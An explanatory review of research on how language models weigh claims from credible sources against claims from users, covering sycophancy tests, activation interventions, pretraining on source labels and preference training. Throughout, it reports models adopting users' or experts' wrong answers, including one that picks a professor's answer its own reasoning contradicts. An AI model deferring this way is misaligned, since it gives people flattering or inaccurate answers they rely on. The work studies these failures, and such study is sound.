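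Shapira and colleagues found the same order in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts and reference works had more influence than the user, who had more influence than an unnamed friend or stranger. When the user and a credible source named different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

Researchers often explain *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with users, as an attempt to please them. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models followed the user's wrong claim about equally often in both cases. At least on factual questions, they seem to treat the user's claim largely as evidence, and the same claim from a verified source as stronger evidence.

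### Removing a direction

Kumar and Chopra next asked whether a model handles the two kinds of claim the same way internally. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its *activations*. A *direction* is a pattern of change in those numbers. To find the source direction, they averaged the activations over many wrong-source prompts and subtracted the average for the neutral prompts. They found the user direction the same way, using the user's wrong claims.

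Removing a direction erases whatever part of the activations lies along it. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the model continues its calculation with

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For example, erasing the direction (1, 0) from activations of (5, 2) leaves (0, 2), so the model can no longer use any information the first number carried. If the model then agrees with the source less often, the erased part helped produce that agreement.

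The table shows how removal changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

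Removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. The two directions had less distinct effects on agreement with the user, and in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced that agreement slightly more than removing the user direction did.

Two other models don't fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing a third direction, which represents the model's usual assistant persona, reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction did, so the effect can't be attributed to the source. Gemma-4 often followed the wrong source, but removing a similar direction, fitted to correct and wrong source notes together, lowered its agreement only from 58.7% to 55.8%. That direction seemed to encode the presence of an endorsement in the prompt without controlling whether the model followed it.

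### Two directions that nearly coincide

The results are puzzling because the source and user directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.90 and 0.995. If the similarity is c, removing one direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the other. For GPT-OSS, c is 0.995, so removing the user direction leaves only about 10% of the average shift that the source note produces, yet the model still followed the source nearly as often as before.

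Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents someone having endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder distinguishes a source from a user. This is an interpretation, since they did not isolate the shared part. If it is correct, the small remainder has a very large influence on the answer.

A separate intervention on the models' activations supports the idea. The experimenters calculated the difference between the source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and used the result to make the models' internal representation of a source's claim more like that of a user's claim. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement in the three models without any change to the text. The intervention may have changed how the models represented the word "verified" as well as who was speaking.

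Other evidence suggests more overlap between giving in to users and following sources. Shapira and colleagues searched two small models for the parameters that most supported giving in to users, then set 1,000 of them to zero in each model. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also followed credible sources less often, even when the source would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, they found about a third of the same parameters.

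These findings are compatible if the two behaviours share some but not all of their mechanisms. A lower rate of agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources after removal.

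### From first-year student to physician

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. It added a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B" and varied the source's expertise in four steps. Endorsements generally had more effect as the stated expertise rose. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on medical questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% correctly.

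| Person endorsing an answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Because the study includes correct endorsements, we can roughly check whether the physician had too much influence. If the physician's errors are unrelated to the model's, the endorsement helps on average when the physician is right more than 35.6 / (38.1 + 35.6) ≈ 48% of the time. Most physicians would presumably do better than that on a medical exam, so their endorsements should improve this model's accuracy overall, even though it makes confident errors when they are wrong.

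The model's response to the first-year student is a clearer mistake. It became less accurate when the student endorsed the right answer. On a question with four options, anyone who is right more than 25% of the time provides some evidence for the answer they choose.

The unassisted scores may understate what some models know, though. Phi-4 scored only 27% on the same exam without an endorsement, close to guessing, and improved even when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. The study also read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the reasoning models couldn't reason before answering. This weakens its conclusion that reasoning doesn't protect them.

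Mammen and colleagues also reduced the influence of experts by subtracting a direction derived from the difference between a professor's and a schoolchild's writing style. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up, found that a single direction doesn't always work. The researchers recorded how a physician's hint changed the activations on each question. Adding that change back without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%. One possible reason is that the hints named different letters, so averaging cancelled out the information about which to choose. The trivia questions had only two options, so a model that rejected one answer had only one other to choose.

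### Whether reasoning helps

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, did let models reason before answering. They added a false statement from an expert, such as a Harvard history professor, to ten-option questions. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by two reasoning models and by related models that answer without extended reasoning.

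| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted the expert much better than DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics and chemistry, but not in history or psychology. Reasoning may help mainly when a model can work out the answer itself and compare it with the expert's. On a history question about the emancipation of Russia's serfs, R1's reasoning included evidence against the professor's answer, but R1 chose that answer anyway.

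The second pair shows no such advantage, but its figures are less reliable. Each subject had only 100 questions, and R1-70b's accuracy on unaltered mathematics questions was 57% in this experiment and 37% in another part of the study.

When the models instead compared two responses, attaching a fake citation to the worse one did little harm, and average accuracy on one dataset rose by 8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that models defer more on difficult factual questions. But the labels also differed, since one was a citation and the other a named professor stating the answer, so the label, and not only the task, could explain the contrast.

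A warning not to trust experts without checking the facts raised the five models' average accuracy in chemistry from 39% to 53%, close to the 55% they scored without the professor's claim. A general request to check their reasoning for bias raised it to 55%. The second prompt may have done more than reduce deference, since R1-70b scored 60% with it and 40% on the original questions without the claim.

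## What pretraining could teach a model about sources

A language model could start to favour some outlets during pretraining, before anyone trains it to follow instructions. It could learn their *reputations*, because the web contains a great deal of text about news outlets, and learning to predict that text involves learning what people think of them. It could also learn sources' *track records*. If claims credited to one source usually agree with the rest of the training text, and claims credited to another often don't, a model that keeps track of the difference will predict text better.

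An invented example shows why a source's track record helps with prediction. Suppose many web pages report a date from source A or source B and then give the official date. Only two dates are possible each time, and the two sources appear equally often. A's date matches the official one in 95% of cases and B's in 60%. Training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the date that actually followed. A model that ignores the source does best if it assigns a match a probability of 77.5%, which gives an average penalty of 0.53. A model that assigns a match 95% for A and 60% for B has an average penalty of 0.44. Training therefore favours the model that tells the sources apart, even though nobody has labelled either one as reliable.

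The two routes could produce different preferences. If an outlet is accurate but people mostly criticise it, a model would trust it more because of its track record and less because of its reputation.

### Counting an outlet's mentions

Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of the reputation explanation. Their prompts asked which article best met "journalistic standards", so the models might have favoured outlets whose names often appear with that phrase. The researchers searched ten large collections of pretraining text and counted the documents containing both the phrase and an outlet's name. The tested models' training data isn't public, so the researchers assumed that it shares much of its web text with these collections.

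The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in few documents but ranked high. The counts also varied substantially between collections.

This rules out the idea that models favour the names they have seen most often with the phrase, but they could still learn from what the documents say, because a count doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. Suppose outlet A appears with "journalistic standards" in 1,000 documents, of which 800 say it falls short of them, and outlet B appears in 200, of which 160 say it meets them. A's count is five times B's, but a model that has learned to predict these documents has mostly seen A criticised and B praised, so it would probably rank B higher.

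The count is also a narrow measure of reputation. People often discuss an outlet's quality using other terms, such as "tabloid", "retraction" or "Pulitzer Prize". A document can also contain both the phrase and the outlet's name without using the phrase to describe the outlet, for example when Fox News accuses a rival of poor standards. A more informative analysis would classify what each passage says about the outlet and compare the share of favourable passages with the models' rankings.

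Even a close match would not prove that the passages caused the preference, because outlets that attract praise may also have good track records. To separate the effect of praise from that of track record, an experimenter could invent an outlet and train copies of a model on text that differs only in what other people say about the outlet.

Liao and Cao make a stronger claim, based on less direct evidence. They write that among models of the same size, the training text largely determines how strongly outlet names affect credibility. In their comparison of two models with about seven billion parameters each, the log-odds of calling the source credible spanned 10.9 across eight outlets in the Qwen model and only 2.3 in LLaVA-OV. But the models come from different developers and differ in more than their pretraining text, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the gap.

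### Learning which label to believe

The best evidence that training can teach a model a source's track record comes from an experiment with artificial sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) started with Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each person's name with a random string, or alias.

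In the first stage of training, the model saw questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions that said who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two source tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. If a definition with the unreliable tag said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates.

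In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some under each tag. When asked about these aliases, it answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, and nothing in the second stage indicated which definitions were true, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions with different random tags.

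Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable a source is because that would explain the rest of its training data.

The tag could even outweigh evidence about the particular case. In one variation, the tags were right for only some of the people. When they were right for half, the model ignored them, as it should. When they were right for 95%, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. The training data also included answers that contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. This resembles authority bias, because the model gave the label more weight than it gave better evidence.

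The researchers also tested a third tag, which the model first saw in the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. On that question, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag rather than to trust the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this result, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one.

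The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This broadly matches tests on news outlets, in which the smallest models had very weak source preferences. However, the task also required knowing facts about the famous people, and larger models know more of these facts.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared how different examples would change the model's parameters. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag tended to change the parameters in directions more similar to those of the questions about the same alias than definitions with the unreliable tag did. Learning a definition with the reliable tag would therefore help more with the questions. It is unclear what produces this alignment. With the usual word order, the researchers could not read the tag from the model's activations while it answered questions. So the model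 seems to have learned less from definitions with the unreliable tag during training, and probably wasn't recalling a definition's source and using it to judge the definition when answering.

Unlike in a label swap, where the label is in the prompt when the model makes its choice, the tag in this experiment appeared only during training, and the experiment measured which statements the model treated as true afterwards. It shows that a model can learn which label goes with true statements, but not that the model would pick an article because it carried that label. The data were also artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that someone still needs to reproduce the effect with the kind of text that real models learn from.

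A track record learned this way would also measure how well a source agrees with other text rather than how accurate it is. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make an unreliable source look consistent with that text.

### Web addresses in the training text

Developers usually discard a page's web address before pretraining, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. A model trained this way can therefore learn a source's track record only from names that remain in the text, such as a byline or "Reuters reported". In several experiments, researchers have put source labels back to see what a model learns from them.

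Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts small models could store from invented biographies. One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest consisted of "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that most of them never appeared. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography cut this loss to a factor of two, even with no explanation of what the token meant.

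Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in good information. But the junk biographies were the same kind of text as the useful ones, neither false nor badly written, and differed only in that their facts came up too rarely for the model to learn them. The token therefore marked which text was worth memorising, and did not separate true text from false.

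In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each page with its real web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The model did not have to predict the domain but could use it to predict the page. The last 10% used pages without domains, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after this training, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%.

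The researchers then placed a domain before the test questions. The table shows the model's accuracy on four tests of science and everyday knowledge.

| Domain before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

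Naming 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered accuracy on every test, and naming a trivia site raised it. These label effects are not signs of trust, because the model was continuing a page as if it came from that site, and a 4chan page may be more likely to contain a wrong answer. A trivia site also has many questions followed by short answers, so some of its advantage may come from the format. Made-up domains such as factquizmaster.com also raised accuracy, which suggests that the model responded partly to the words in the address. Some models responded similarly to the words in invented newspaper names.

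An ordinary model made much less use of domains. Placing a suitable made-up domain before each test raised its average by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the model trained with domains. But starting with en.wikipedia.org made both models' text less toxic, so ordinary pretraining had taught the ordinary model at least something about the kind of text associated with that domain.

A further test helps to separate track record from reputation. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain in the training text with a random string and got the same average score as with the real domains, 56.7%. Nobody has written anything about a random string, so the benefit must have come from the information about which pages belonged together. But short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, and they don't identify a source at all. The researchers suggest that the model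 may learn which groups of pages are useful and give them priority, which would involve a track record. Alternatively, it may organise the text better without learning anything about its quality.

Fan and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that web addresses help mainly by showing how good a page is. They trained models of a similar size with full addresses, with scores for each page's educational quality, or with topic and format labels. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the average result was 47.8% with addresses, 46.6% with quality scores and 46.7% with ordinary training. If the idea were right, the quality scores should have helped too, although a 0 to 5 scale is crude and doesn't directly measure accuracy.

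The benefit of addresses is also less certain than the original result suggests. Without worked examples in the prompt, Fan and colleagues' model scored 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without. They also tried Gao and colleagues' exact method and found no improvement, possibly because they used different data and tests. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests a reason why the benefit depends on longer prompts. A model trained with labels may become worse at working out what kind of text it is reading from only a few words.

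More recently, *MAPLE* (2026) applied the method to news and reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping details of origin in the text. It attributes most of that benefit to the web address, which can reveal both the country and the outlet. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers began each pretraining text with a line of information that included its domain and source. This gave the model far more opportunity than most to connect sources with what they publish. A label swap could test whether it has stronger source preferences than similar models trained without such labels.

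### Exchanging the instruction data

Even if pretraining can create a source preference, later training might replace it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared the influence of the two stages by taking two pretrained models and two sets of instruction data, then fine-tuning each model on each set. It tested for 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question influences the answer, but did not test the effect of outlet labels.

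The pretrained models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets were Tulu-2 and Flan. The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, to see how much the results varied by chance. For every bias, they compared the model's answers under a neutral prompt and one designed to trigger the bias, and scored the difference between −1 and 1. Each model therefore had 32 scores, and the distance between two models' sets of scores measured how much they differed.

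If biases came mainly from instruction data, models trained on the same instructions should have been closest to each other. Instead, models with the same pretraining were. The table compares the two ways of grouping the models. The silhouette score compares each model's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

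| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two instruction datasets. They conclude that biases come primarily from pretraining.

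The comparison suggests that pretraining is the larger of the two influences, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same pretraining still differed a great deal, so neither factor explains most of the variation. The result also can't show that the pretraining text was responsible, because T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture too, and either could affect their biases.

It is uncertain whether source preferences would follow the same pattern. Pretraining might influence them even more, because they depend on knowing particular names, and a model learns most names during pretraining. But Itzhak and colleagues exchanged instruction data and did not test preference training, which could reward answers that rely on well-known sources. Khan and colleagues also found, in two models that share a Llama base, that later training can considerably change how strong a source preference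 is. Repeating Itzhak and colleagues' exchange with outlet labels would show how much each stage contributes.

### Why models agree about outlets

Models from different companies rank outlets similarly, which is another argument that the rankings come from pretraining. Khan and colleagues suggest that this agreement may be due to shared web text. Models trained on the same web pages would probably share errors as well as correct rankings.

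But several other causes would also make models agree. Developers may use similar preference data, or hire people with similar views to judge responses. They may also train their models on the outputs of other models, which could pass on a preference that began in only one of them. Some agreement would arise even without shared data, because outlets differ in quality and models that learn about them separately should reach some of the same conclusions.

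To decide between these explanations, we need to know how much more likely agreement is under one than under another. Suppose shared web text would produce the observed agreement 90% of the time and similar later training would produce it 80% of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds after seeing the agreement would be 0.9 to 0.8, or about 53% to 47%, which is hardly a change.

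Khan and colleagues provide a little evidence from tests of DeepSeek-Llama and DeepSeek-Qwen, two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Outlet names affected DeepSeek-Qwen's choices between news articles much more than DeepSeek-Llama's, so learning from the same model did not give them equally strong preferences. Their rankings of the outlets could still have become more alike.

Base models would be a better test, because they have had no preference training. If base models from different developers already ranked outlets alike, similar preference data could not be the only cause. Recent base models may have learned from other models' outputs, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. An older model such as Pythia, whose training dataset dates from 2020, would mostly avoid that problem.

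## What preference training adds

Preference training can create or remove a source preference. Song and colleagues showed both by training models to choose between products while controlling how often one shop's label appeared on the better product.

The experiment used 5,000 pairs of search results from different sites, in which one product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other. Invented shop labels, such as Kelto and Varnis, replaced the real names. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the models to select the better product. The target shop, here Kelto, had the better product in half of the pairs in a balanced version of the data, in 80% of them in a second version, and in 20% in a third. Only the labels differed between the versions, and the models saw every pair in both orders.

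The test used new pairs of products that met the same requirements, with every combination of label and place. The table shows the share of choices for the target shop, as a range across three models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT). The target is Amazon in the last three rows.

| Shops | Before DPO | Target better in 50% of training pairs | In 80% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
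| Invented shops | about 50% | about 50% | 70.1–75.1% | 24.5–28.5% |
| Amazon and eBay | 53.7–58.0% | 50.0–51.1% | 78.3–82.2% | 19.3–24.8% |
| Amazon and Etsy | 56.8–62.7% | 51.0–51.9% | 79.0–82.5% | 17.7–23.8% |
| Amazon and AliExpress | 54.6–60.0% | 49.7–51.1% | 78.0–82.4% | 18.4–25.3% |

A 73% to 27% split between the labels means the training produced a label effect of roughly 46 percentage points for shops that don't exist. Amazon's share moved even further in both directions. The models' initial preference for Amazon therefore did little to stop training from lowering its share, and balanced training almost eliminated that preference.

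### How a partial association becomes a strong preference

DPO has no rule about labels. It only raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. If Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the better response, the penalty for each pair is

−log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Song and colleagues set β, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point, to 0.1. Suppose a model began with no preference, ignored the products and learned only from the labels. If the target was on the better product in 80% of pairs, the model's average penalty would be lowest when σ(0.1Δ) = 0.8, where Δ is the log-odds of choosing the target. This gives Δ = ln 4 / 0.1 ≈ 13.9, or odds of about a million to one, so the model would choose the target practically every time.

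The trained models stopped well short of this, probably because they could also read the products. Since the better product always won, a model that judged the products perfectly would not have needed the labels. The labels helped when a model couldn't tell which product was better, because the target had the better one four times out of five. The models wrongly kept favouring the target in the test, where its label no longer indicated the better product, but they had no way to detect this change.

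This doesn't show that preference training created the source preferences of released models, because the training data contained only shopping choices, in the same prompt as the test, and the association was strong. The results before DPO also suggest that at least one preference began earlier. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a checkpoint saved after instruction tuning but before preference training, already chose Amazon 58% to 63% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares its base model and has had preference training from Meta, did so 54% to 57% of the time. Tulu's preference for Amazon can't have come from its own preference training, though its instruction data could have passed on the preferences of the models that wrote parts of it.

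### Sources in real preference data

Preference training would have this effect in practice only if people or automated judges preferred responses that use certain sources. *Search Arena* (2025) found such associations in users' choices between AI search answers. Users tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (coefficient 0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media (0.057), and to prefer answers that didn't cite Wikipedia (−0.071).

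These associations are very weak. If the coefficients are log-odds, as is usual in such analyses, a coefficient of 0.073 raises an even chance of winning to 51.8%. A label that accompanies the winner 80% of the time would have a coefficient of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, about 19 times as large.

The users may not have been reacting to the names. *Search Arena* suggests that Wikipedia's articles are often too long and broad for the question, and that people don't want them for questions about current events. But DPO could learn the association whatever its cause. In Song and colleagues' data, the labels did not influence which product won, yet the models still learned to favour the target.

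There is less evidence that users prefer answers that cite particular news outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no statistically significant association between users' preferences and the characteristics of the outlets an answer cited. However, over 98% of the citations were to left-leaning or centrist outlets, so there was little data on how users respond to right-leaning ones.

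Preference training can also change which names a model recommends, even when those names rarely appear in the preference data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared the brand that models name first in a category with the one they recommend. For running shoes, models name Nike first but recommend Brooks. Across 102 models, the two brands differed in 26 of 42 categories.

The study then followed open models through their training. The base models already leaned towards the recommended brand when a sentence was phrased as advice. Instruction tuning mostly didn't change the choice, DPO changed it in all three training pipelines, and later reinforcement learning had little further effect. The change could be large even for ordinary products. When asked to choose a sauce, the base version of OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time, and the DPO version picked it 67% of the time.

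The DPO data contained almost no comparisons between brands, so the models can't have learned these choices the way Song and colleagues' models learned to favour Kelto. Perhaps they learned a more general idea, such as that good advice avoids the obvious answer, and applied it to brands. If something similar happens with news outlets, counting the outlets in the preference data would not reveal it. However, these models chose a name with no content attached, which is closer to stating a preference than to choosing an article under a label.

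The effect of DPO also depends on what the preference data reward. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for a preference for harmless options in successive checkpoints of OLMo models. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference appeared suddenly at the DPO stage. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without acquiring it. The Instruct model's preference data compared chat responses, while the Think model's compared the reasoning of a stronger and a weaker model.

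### Hints that base models seemed to ignore

Comparing released models with their base models can also show what later training adds. The largest comparisons use misleading hints instead of outlet names. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs of models on seven kinds of hint, including a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of what the model said before.

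The table shows how many times each model answered correctly without the hint but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

| Model family | Base model | Tuned model | Base as share of tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

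By these counts, four of the five base models almost never gave in. Qwen's base model gave in more often than its tuned version. One possible reason is that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. A base model may therefore already show some effects of instruction tuning.

A base model could also encode a hint without following it. To test this, the researchers divided the questions by whether the tuned model had followed the hint, and showed the base model the same prompts. They looked for a direction in the base model's activations that separated the two groups, and tested it on questions from another dataset. The tuned model may follow hints more often on harder questions, so the direction might only reflect difficulty. To check for this, they repeated the procedure with the hints removed. If the groups were easier to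 separate with the hints present, that would suggest the base model had encoded them.

They scored each direction by the chance that it would rank a random question from one group above a random question from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. In the four base models other than Qwen, the hints improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09. The user's suggested answer, the hint most like a claim with a named source, was an exception and raised the score from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.83 in the tuned models. For five other kinds of hint, the average improvement was 0.03. The method also detects only the tuned model's pattern, so it could miss a base model that responded to hints on different questions.

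Gupta and colleagues conclude that later training largely shapes how susceptible a model is to hints. Even if they are right, preference training may not be the stage responsible. In OLMo-2, the share of correct answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during instruction tuning, before DPO began.

### The format of the prompt

A more basic problem with the counts is that a base model may be unable to answer chat-style prompts properly. If it initially answers 30 of 1,000 questions correctly, hints can make it change at most 30 correct answers, however strongly they influence it.

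In October, three of the researchers tested this and substantially revised the earlier account (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit*). Four of the six base models gave hardly any correct answers in chat format, but base models often gave in when the prompts were plain text, which both base and tuned models can read. Tuning significantly reduced how often four of the six models gave in and increased it for one, OLMo-2, from 33% to 43%. That increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote instead of their answer probabilities.

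The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained misleading hints. In chat format, the model chose the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of prompts, compared with 80% for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, whose instruction data had 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect. The model didn't need preference training or examples of following hints. It seems mainly to have learned to answer in chat format, where it used hints much as it already did in plain text.

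The training stage after preference training strengthened the effect of hints. After DPO, the developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. The hints' effect on answer probabilities increased in 12 of 13 comparisons, including by about 5 percentage points for Tulu-3-8B on the main set of hints.

To see what had changed, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. For suggested answers, the swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's response. The reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how the model attends to a hint, although nothing in this stage rewarded it for trusting anyone.

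None of these hints was the name of an outlet or shop. The earlier study can't rule out source preferences in base models, but the later one doesn't establish them either. Together, the studies show that testing base models only in chat format could make a preference from pretraining look like a product of later training.

### Firmer answers and larger shifts

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing source labels. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five families of small open models. Before each question, they inserted a sentence such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B", varying the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the wording.

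They separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a claim moves it. The model's *lead* is

log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

and the *push* is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Tuning can lower the flip rate even as a source's influence grows. In an invented example, a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, for a lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A professor's claim reduces that lead by 1.5, so the model changes its answer. After tuning, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, for a lead of ln 95 ≈ 4.6. The professor's claim now reduces the lead by 3.0, twice as much as before, but the model keeps its answer.

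Later training increased the models' leads by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset, often without much improvement in accuracy. This affects any comparison based on flip rates. The frontier models in the experiment on research papers may have changed fewer recommendations because their leads were larger, not because more extensive training had trained them to disregard prestige.

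The base models already ranked the claims by push much as the tuned models did. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across models and datasets, the base and tuned versions agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the ten comparisons changed only the wording, such as "said" or "insisted", so the figure covers more than the choice of speaker.

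Part of any claim's effect comes from mentioning an option at all. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the professor's authority added about 1 to the log-odds beyond a mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, it added between 2 and 4, multiplying the odds by about 7 to 55. In the models built on Llama-3.1, it added about as much as in the base model. Later training can therefore greatly strengthen a preference that pretraining created, but doesn't always.

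Later training slightly improved how the models treated the unreliable stranger. A claim from someone who is nearly always wrong should make the option they name less likely. In the base models, the claim made the option more likely, by about as much as a mention did. The tuned models in every family discounted the stranger's claim somewhat, but not enough to make the option less likely. The discount grew over the stages of Tulu-3's training.

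Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user objected to the model's answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, while tuned models often gave them up. This fits the earlier evidence that following a source and giving in to a user only partly overlap.

Base models have been found to struggle in chat format, but Yao and colleagues found that the format made little difference. A likely explanation is that they wrote "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, which leads even a base model to continue with a letter. Their study covers mainly models with seven or eight billion parameters and has no outlet names, so it doesn't show whether a base model that trusts a professor more than a stranger would also rank Reuters above Breitbart.

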